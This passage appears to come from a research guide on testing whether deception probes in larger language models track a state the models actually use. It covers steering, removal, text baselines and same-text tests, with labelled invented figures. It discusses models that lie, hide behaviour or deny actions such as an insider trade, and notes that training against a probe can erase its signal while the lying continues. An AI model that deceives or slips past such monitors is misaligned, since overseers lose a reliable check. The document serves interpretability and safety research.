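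It is 0 if the push does nothing and 1 if the model treats the false statements just like true ones. They compared logistic regression with the mean difference, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Averaged over four sets of training statements, the effects were:

| Direction | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
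|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on these statements. But a team that used only logistic regression would conclude that the larger model relies on truth far more than the smaller one. With the mean-difference probe, the effect of turning false statements into true ones hardly changes with model size.

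The calibration may explain part of this. If the angle between $w$ and the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ is $\varphi$, the push along $w$ has length $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\cos\varphi$. A probe tilted 75 degrees from the mean difference therefore gives a push about a quarter as long as $\Delta\mu$. If logistic probes are less tilted in the larger model, their effect will grow with model size even if the model's use of truth does not.

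A probe's direction can differ from the mean difference because the probe also cancels noise. Suppose one entry of the activation holds the concept plus some noise, and a second entry holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, although the concept affects only the first. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the mean difference and the best probe on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that changed the output most were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A weak effect from pushing the activation along a probe's weights is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

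A strong effect also doesn't always show that the model is using truth. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. It detected truth poorly on several datasets, but shifting Llama 2 13B's activations along the mean difference for likelihood still had an effect of 0.70. Truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated in the test statements, so the experiment can't show which of the two the model was using.

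### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention is informative only if it changes the target property and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well interventions met both requirements in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using separate validation probes trained on data not used to design the intervention.

Completeness measures how closely the validation probe's output matches the intended result. Let $\hat P$ be the probabilities from the validation probe after the intervention, $P^*$ the intended ones, and $\delta$ the total variation distance, which for two possible values is just the difference in the probability of either one. Then

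$$c_{\text{counterfactual}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*), \qquad c_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $k$ is the number of possible values. For a counterfactual intervention, $P^*$ puts all the probability on the new value. For removal, it spreads the probability evenly.

Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for some other property change:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m},$$

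where $m$ is the largest change possible. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, by contrast, describes a probe.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of $c$ and $s$, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). The results at the last layer were:

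| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. With identical directions, AlterRep's counterfactual edits reached full completeness, while INLP's removal reached 0.33. At 0.33, the validation probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 83%, instead of the 50% that complete removal would produce.

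Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without a number, so removal creates activations unlike any that the model normally computes. This also casts some doubt on the low score, because the validation probes weren't trained on such activations, and their confidence may be arbitrary rather than a sign of leftover information.

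The same problem applies to deception. It is easy to write an honest version of a lie, but hard to imagine a response that is neither honest nor dishonest about what the model believes. *From Directions to Cones (2025)*, which studies multidimensional representations of truth, combines both kinds of test. It steers the model to answer "Yes" to false statements, and removes a direction from the activations for true statements, which is expected to make the model answer "No". But if the removal deleted the information about whether a statement is true, the model should become uncertain. A firm "No" would suggest that the model answers "No" by default, or that the altered activation resembles that of a false statement.

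### A concept stored twice

Even when removal works as intended on one direction, the concept may survive elsewhere. Let $y$ be 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and suppose the activation stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads only the first entry, then $w = (1,0)$ and removal gives

$$h' = (y,y) - y\,(1,0) = (0,y).$$

The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second entry. If the model reads the second entry, its output stays the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the concept. If the model reads the first entry, its output collapses even though the second entry still encodes $y$. The concept is gone only after a second round of removal, which gives $(0,0)$.

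The example depends on the probe preferring one entry, because removing the direction of a probe that weighted both equally would remove both copies at once. Such a preference is likely when one entry is noisier than the other. If the first entry has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best probe gives the first entry 25 times as much weight. A new probe trained after removing that direction still has an AUROC of 0.997.

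*Refit the Probe* shows how common this is in trained networks. Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer models on three tasks with a known internal quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

On two of the tasks, removing one direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which is usually interpreted to mean that they hardly use the quantity. Repeated removal reversed this conclusion. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, it eliminated 78% to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. On the third task, counting open brackets, removing one direction lowered some models' accuracy by about a third, although new probes did as well as before. So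 removing a single direction can't establish whether a model needs a concept.

The exception was one training run of the Mamba architecture, in which repeated removal brought new probes down to chance and the model still solved the task. This null result is informative because the researcher had checked that no linear probe could still find the quantity.

Repeated removal becomes harder in wider models. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters. Deleting 256 of their 768 dimensions removed most of their accuracy on the odd-or-even task, but reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases overall. Jiang's largest layer-by-layer sweep covered a model with only 410 million parameters. A quantity that a network computes exactly at every token is also a much cleaner target than deception.

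### A persona that moves the probe

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) applied removal to a case closer to lying. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, they labeled 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 as true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes also gave these falsehoods higher readings with the persona.

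When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised acceptance of the falsehoods from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at 57%. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the persona changes an internal truth state and the model answers from that state. Readings from a second probe, placed where the model generates its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but that probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

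These results show that a probe can track the answer closely while its direction contributes little to it. They don't yet show that the model answers without any representation of truth. Given what happened in the small networks, a second copy of the truth signal, or a nonlinear one, could be driving the answers. Training new probes on the altered activations would test this. If those probes also fail, the case that the model answers without representing truth becomes much stronger. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, which seems right.

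### What positive and null results support

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction harms the output | The model is sensitive to that direction | Whether it needs the concept, which may still be readable |
| Removing one direction changes nothing | Very little | Other copies of the concept |
| Repeated removal does more harm than random removal | The model needs something in the removed directions | Whether that is the concept or a correlate |
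| Repeated removal changes nothing, and new probes fail | The model doesn't need a linear code at that layer | Nonlinear codes, and use before or after that layer |
| A push changes the output as predicted, and random pushes don't | Later layers respond to the direction | Whether they normally rely on it, and what it represents |
| A push changes nothing | Very little | A better direction, layer or strength |

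For a positive result, the predicted change has to be specific. This is easy for grammar, because a plural subject takes a plural verb. It is less clear what the model would use the state for in deception. It might use the state to choose the false answer, to keep a cover story consistent, or only to answer a later question about its honesty.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that pushing activations along a deception direction can change a model's judgments of deception but have little effect on how deceptive its own replies are. They trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same facts under honest and deceptive system prompts. They then had the model judge whether the assistant in a transcript was being deceptive, while they pushed the transcript's activations along the difference between the class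 means. On honest role-playing transcripts, a push of twice the gap between the classes moved the verdict about 35% of the way to its value for deceptive ones. In a second test, they applied the same kind of push while the model wrote its own replies. Another model rated each reply for deception from 1 to 10, and the average moved by at most 1.3 points.

The direction therefore has a causal role, but it affects how the model judges deception in a text much more than whether the model itself deceives. Even the effect on its judgments is hard to interpret, because a push in the opposite direction made the honest role-playing transcripts seem more deceptive too, by 12%. This looks partly like general disruption, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't test random directions to measure that. The ratings also come from only 24 replies per condition, and nobody had compared the judge with human raters.

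The Bird Labs organism would allow a sharper test, since the same denial is a lie to enterprise customers but not to free ones. A researcher could swap the probe's component between the two denials, then ask the organism whether it had responded truthfully. If the model uses the state to report on itself, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should move towards their values for the other customer type. Asking for a GPU recommendation instead would test whether the state also drives the hidden behaviour.

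### Adding interventions to a scaling curve

Running such a test at every model size gives a second curve, which plots effect against size. The test needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length, because any large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt the model.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show how comparing a probe's direction with random directions can affect the curve across model sizes. In five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict the model's final answer before it began its written reasoning, then pushed activations along the probe's direction while it reasoned. This often flipped the answer, and the difference in effect between the probe's direction and random directions was largest in the two largest models.

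Cox and colleagues report that the probe's direction worked about equally well at all sizes, and that the gap between it and random directions widened because random pushes had less effect in the larger models. The wider gap therefore need not mean that larger models make more use of the pre-computed answer. With invented numbers, if the probe's direction flips 60% of answers at both sizes, while random directions flip 45% on the small model and 15% on the large one, the gap triples from 15 to 45 percentage points although the probe's direction has the same effect.

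They suggest that larger models have sparser features, but there are simpler reasons to expect random pushes to have less effect in larger models. In a space with $n$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$ with any given direction. That is 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.011 at 8,192, so a random push of fixed length moves the wider model only about a third as far along any direction that matters. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe's direction was tested on questions the model had answered correctly, while the random directions were tested on 50 questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. Small models get more questions wrong, and their answers to those questions may change more easily, which would inflate the effect of random pushes in small models.

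A fairer control matches the probe's direction in variance as well as length. *Refit the Probe* chose random directions along which the activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. Matching the variance matters because a probe trained on standardised activations can point in a direction along which the original activations barely vary, and removing such a direction has little effect whatever it represents.

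For a deception probe, a reasonable procedure at each model size would be:

1. Decide which output should change, and in which direction, before running the test.
2. Choose the layer on separate data by the size of the effect, because the most readable layer often isn't the most influential. In Jiang's 160-million-parameter Pythia model, bracket depth was most readable at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did most damage at layer 7.
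3. Push along the mean difference as well as the probe's weights.
4. Set the strength so that the push disturbs unrelated text equally in every model.
5. Repeat with at least 20 random directions, and plot their effect as a separate line.

For the fourth step, Sadeghi and Becker measure the disturbance as the average change in next-token predictions over a set $N$ of neutral sentences,

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

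where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Equal values of $K$ are a better basis for comparing models than equal lengths, because activations differ in scale between models. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in their Llama model and at least 4,000 in their Gemma model.

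The normalised indirect effect can be misleading for small models. Its denominator is the difference between the model's answers on the two classes, which may be tiny if the model performs poorly on the question. If that difference is 0.05, a disturbance of 0.03 gives an effect of 0.6. In a large model with a difference of 0.9, the same disturbance gives an effect of about 0.03. Plotting the raw change next to the ratio would show when a large effect is due to a small denominator.

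Deleting a single direction might have less effect in larger models even if they rely on the concept more. Boxo and colleagues found more directions that predict the deception label in larger models, so deleting one would leave more of them in place. Repeated removal avoids this problem only if it reduces new probes to chance accuracy at every model size. Otherwise, the researcher should report how well the new probes still perform and treat the measured effect as a lower bound.

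### Whether a monitor needs a state that the model uses

A monitor needs only a reliable sign of lying to flag lies, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever without believing that the fever caused it. FAR.AI, the group behind the FIBS probes, makes this kind of case in *SynthDeception (2026)*, a set of synthetic scenarios for AI agents. The case rests on probes detecting sabotage and deception better than strong monitors that see only an agent's actions, which could be true even if the agents never used the states the probes read.

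It is hard to know when a sign of lying will stay dependable. If a model needs a state in order to lie, that state should be present whenever it lies in that way. A state the model doesn't use can fade or change without affecting what the model does, so it may be missing when the model lies. For example, the signals that Carmichael measured in Pythia weakened during training while the models got better at predicting text. The activation probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did well on lies the models were prompted to tell but much worse on lies they were trained to tell. It is unknown whether the models used the states these probes read, so the worse results can't be attributed to lack of use.

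Whether the model uses what the probe reads matters most when developers train the model against its own detector. In the example of the concept stored twice, if the probe reads the first entry and the model uses the second to lie, training that penalises a high probe score can clear the first entry without changing the lying. If the probe and the model use the same entry, the training can't clear it without affecting the lying, although it could still move the information to another entry.

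Showing that larger models use a concept of deception requires the interventions, however good the monitor is. The interventions aren't strictly needed to show only that the models have an internal state that tracks their lies, since same-text tests and transfer bear on that more directly. But if the interventions have a specific causal effect that grows with model size, while the effect of random pushes of matched strength does not grow, that would be hard to explain by tone, length or a better-fitted probe.

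## A worked assessment of one rising curve

Interventions take the most work of these checks, so it makes sense to run the others first and stop if one of them explains the curve. The example below does this for a family of four models, which is invented, as are all the figures except those attributed to a named study.

| AUROC (invented) | 1B | 7B | 70B | 400B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, familiar scenarios | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
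| Text-only classifier, same examples | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Same probe, held-out scenarios | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Each model writes its own responses, so the text-only score can change with size. The team wants to know which of the four claims the results support: that some classifier can decode the label, that a simple one can, that the decoded state tracks departures from the model's belief, and that the model uses this state.

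### Checks on stored data

The easiest check is to read a random sample of the 1B model's responses and count how many of the labelled lies are real. If all four models represented lying equally well and the 400B labels were perfect, label noise could explain the 1B score of 0.72 only if 49% of that model's labelled lies were real. Suppose the sample shows that 93% are. Correcting for the noise raises the 1B score to only 0.74, so cleaner labels at larger sizes can't explain the curve, and the team moves on to the next check.

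Refitting the probes on stored activations takes little extra compute. Suppose every learning curve has levelled off, the layers were chosen fairly, and a control with fixed random labels stays near 0.55 at every size. These results would rule out a shortage of training data, a lucky choice of layer and memorised prompts as explanations for the rise in accuracy.

The text-only classifier is the first check to give a worrying result. Its score rises from 0.70 to 0.88, so the larger models' lies are easier to recognise from their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that a classifier that counted words and phrases in the conversation predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, close to the 0.94 to 0.98 of published probes. In the invented family, the probe scores higher than the text-only classifier at every size, by 0.02, 0.04,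 0.06 and 0.07.

### What the probe adds to the text

These scores can't be divided into shares of an effect, because AUROCs aren't additive and the two scores may overlap to any degree. The text score rises by 0.18 and the probe score by 0.23, so wording seems to explain 78% of the rise, which makes the probe look almost redundant. Measured another way, the probe closes 7% of the distance between the text score and a perfect score at 1B and 58% at 400B, which makes it look increasingly valuable. Garg recommends this second kind of ratio, but for explained variance and accuracy, not AUROC.

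For the 1B model, the benefit of combining the two scores depends on how much they overlap. Separately, they have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, with the probe's being the higher. Suppose both scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. If their correlation within each class is 0.9, combining them gives an AUROC of 0.72, no better than the probe alone. If they are uncorrelated, the combination reaches 0.78.

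*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case. If activations held only the grammatical information that a word's identity leaves open, they would score below a classifier given just the word, even though they contain exactly what that classifier lacks. The paper therefore compares that baseline alone with the baseline plus the activations. For ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score had put the second layer 0.04 bits behind the first on broad parts of speech. The new comparison reduced the gap to 0.02 bits.

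For a deception probe, the team can fit two small classifiers, one on the text score alone and one on both scores:

$$P(\text{lie}) = \sigma(a + b\,s_{\text{text}} + c\,s_{\text{probe}}).$$

Both scores must come from examples that neither the probe nor the text classifier saw in training. The team fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ on half of these examples and computes the log loss on the other half:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(y_i), \qquad \text{gain} = L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{text+probe}}.$$

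With equal classes, guessing costs 1 bit per example. Hewitt and colleagues add the whole activation vector, but adding only the probe's score means one extra weight for every model, so wider models get no extra capacity at this stage. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the invented family gives:

| | 1B | 7B | 70B | 400B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, text and probe together | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
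| Increase over text alone | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Log loss, text alone (bits) | 0.907 | 0.826 | 0.712 | 0.627 |
| Log loss, text and probe | 0.865 | 0.736 | 0.546 | 0.392 |
| Drop in log loss | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.166 | 0.235 |

From 70B to 400B, the increase in AUROC stays at 0.07, while the drop in log loss grows by about 40%. This pattern is familiar in medical statistics. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, notes that many markers strongly linked to heart disease barely change the AUROC of existing risk models, and recommends checking the likelihood first. Cook also warns that a better fit may make no difference to decisions. The insensitivity of AUROC isn't a reason to drop it, and Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, trace one well-known criticism of its statistical properties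 to simulations that misused a standard test.

The drop grows with model size, so the probe is not just repeating what this text classifier detects. A better classifier might still detect everything the probe does from the same text, so the team continues testing. It could have stopped here if the drop had been close to zero at every size.

### Held-out scenarios

For the next check, the team collects new data by running each model on kinds of scenario that the probe never saw. They score this data with the same probe, without retraining it, because retraining would make the comparison ambiguous. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes retrained for each of 14 prompt variants had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on one Llama model, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

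The LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports a curve that fails this check. Probes on three Llama models scored the same responses, and their AUROC on familiar data rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. Across 30 tests on unfamiliar datasets, which also included two Gemma models, mean AUROC was 0.468. Easier lies couldn't have caused the rise, because all the models read the same text, but the probes had still learned something specific to each dataset. A team with that result should work on its training data first.

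The invented probe does much better, with AUROC rising from 0.58 to 0.81. Its gap to familiar scenarios stays at 0.14 or 0.15 in AUROC but grows from 0.5 to 1.1 in standard deviations. So part of the improvement is specific to the familiar scenarios, but much of it carries over. This rules out a cue found only in the training scenarios as the full explanation. A cue common to all the scenarios, familiar and invented, such as an instruction to lie or a theme of secrecy, could still explain it.

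Running the text classifier on the held-out scenarios takes almost no compute and helps narrow down the possible explanations. Garg ran this check for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. A text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers fell to chance on Spanish–English translations, while the probes reached 0.97 accuracy. Counts of words and phrases therefore can't explain that transfer.

### Three possible continuations

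The two remaining checks are a same-text test and an intervention. For the first, the team could train a version of the Bird Labs organism at all four sizes. The second is also expensive. With 500 questions, 20 random directions, the probe's direction and the mean difference, each at three strengths, the team needs 33,000 answers per layer and model. The results could continue in three ways:

| | 1B | 7B | 70B | 400B |
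|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-text AUROC, cases A and C | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Same-text AUROC, case B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answers changed beyond random directions, case A | 0 points | 1 point | 6 points | 15 points |
| Answers changed beyond random directions, cases B and C | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

**Case A.** Wording can't produce the same-text scores. With 100 lies and 100 honest statements, however, the standard error near chance is 0.04, so the 7B score of 0.53 is indistinguishable from guessing. A difference of 0.03 would reach two standard errors only with about 740 of each. Even 0.74 may not be strong evidence, since a few random directions did about as well on the matched denials that Al Zami and colleagues collected. If random directions stay below 0.60 at every size in this family, and the probe gives low scores when the organism honestly admits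 its goal, then the 70B and 400B models have a state that tracks the mismatch between belief and statement, and the team goes on to the intervention.

At those two sizes, the intervention changes 6 and 15 percentage points more answers than random directions do. Al Zami and colleagues report a larger effect at a single size. When they subtracted a direction for knowledge, a model's false denials of knowing an answer rose from 5% to 70%, while random directions added at most 10 points. Adding the direction had no usable effect, so testing both signs is worthwhile. The team also has to read the changed answers to check that they are coherent. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, one setting seemed to change the model's behaviour, but 98.3% of the outputs under that setting were repetition loops.

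If the changed answers are coherent and go in the predicted direction, case A supports all four claims for the 70B and 400B models, though support for the fourth claim is strongest at 400B. For the two smaller models, it supports only the first two claims, but it doesn't show that those models lack the state.

The fourth claim also does not cover motive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, suggests comparing two falsehoods in a simulated stock-trading task: denying an insider trade that the model made, which protects its gains, and admitting to one that it didn't make, which gains it nothing. A model that favours only the first is sensitive to the benefit of misleading. Even then, the strategy may come from the prompt or the training data.

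**Case B.** The raw curve, the gain over text and the transfer to new scenarios are as strong as in case A, but the probe can't separate a lie from an honest statement with the same words. The simplest explanation is that larger models encode some general feature of deceptive text more clearly, and that the word-based classifier misses it. At every model size, case B supports only the first two of the four claims. The probe could still be a useful monitor wherever lies have that feature.

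Chance scores are weak evidence that the models have no state for lying, because the probe may have missed it. On the exam questions with a hint in *Telling FIBS*, for example, probes that read many tokens consistently did better than those that read only one. Before concluding more, the team should train a probe directly on some of the matched examples and test it on the rest. It can skip the intervention, because pushing along a direction that doesn't track lying can't show whether the model uses a different state that does track it.

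In case C, the same-text results support the first three claims at 70B and 400B, as in case A. The fourth claim is undecided because an intervention can fail for several reasons even when the model uses the state.

The steering direction may be wrong. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) found that a probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones. Steering along the difference in mean activations between the two groups made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A direction built from the model's output weights cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%. So trying both the probe's weights and the mean difference is not always enough. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth changed the model's behaviour much more than general truth directions.

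The push may also be too weak. *The Truth Was Never Gone* trained models to tell a rival the opposite of a secret bit. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe recovered the true bit perfectly, but pushing along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On Qwen 2.5 14B, a push made 57% of the answers truthful when the bit was 1, but that push was stronger, relative to the size of the activations, than any tried on Gemma. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may also have read a stored copy that the model didn't need.

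In case C, the team should therefore try other layers, directions and strengths, as well as repeated removal, before counting the result against the fourth claim.

### From patterns to explanations

| Pattern as models grow | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rise disappears on confirmed lies or on questions that every model can answer | Cleaner labels or wider knowledge |
| The rise disappears with more training data or a better choice of layer | Unequal measurement |
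| The fixed-label control rises as much as the probe | Easier recognition of individual prompts |
| The text score rises, and the probe's score never lowers the log loss | Lies that are easier to spot in the text |
| The probe improves on familiar scenarios but not on held-out ones | A cue specific to the training data |
| Held-out scores rise, but same-text scores stay at chance | A cue common to many scenarios |
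| Same-text scores rise, but honest admissions of the secret score as high as lies | A clearer representation of the belief, not of lying |
| Same-text scores rise, and interventions have no effect | A state that tracks lying, with its use unknown |
| Same-text scores and specific intervention effects both rise | A state that tracks lying and affects the output |

More than one row can apply to the same curve.

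### What a scaling study should report

- for each model, its family, its total and active parameters, the number of examples left after filtering, and the share of labelled lies that a check confirmed
- the probe's score at every layer, and at a layer chosen on separate data
- learning curves and control-task scores at every size
- text-only and self-report baselines, chosen before anyone sees the probe's scores, with the drop in held-out log loss when the probe's score is added
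- one frozen probe's scores on familiar scenarios, held-out scenarios and same-text tests, with random directions for comparison
- the share of lies caught at a stated false-alarm rate on honest answers from the same scenarios
- intervention effects for the probe's direction and for random directions as separate lines, with the strength used and the share of incoherent outputs
- the slope within each model family, with an error that counts models and not probe runs
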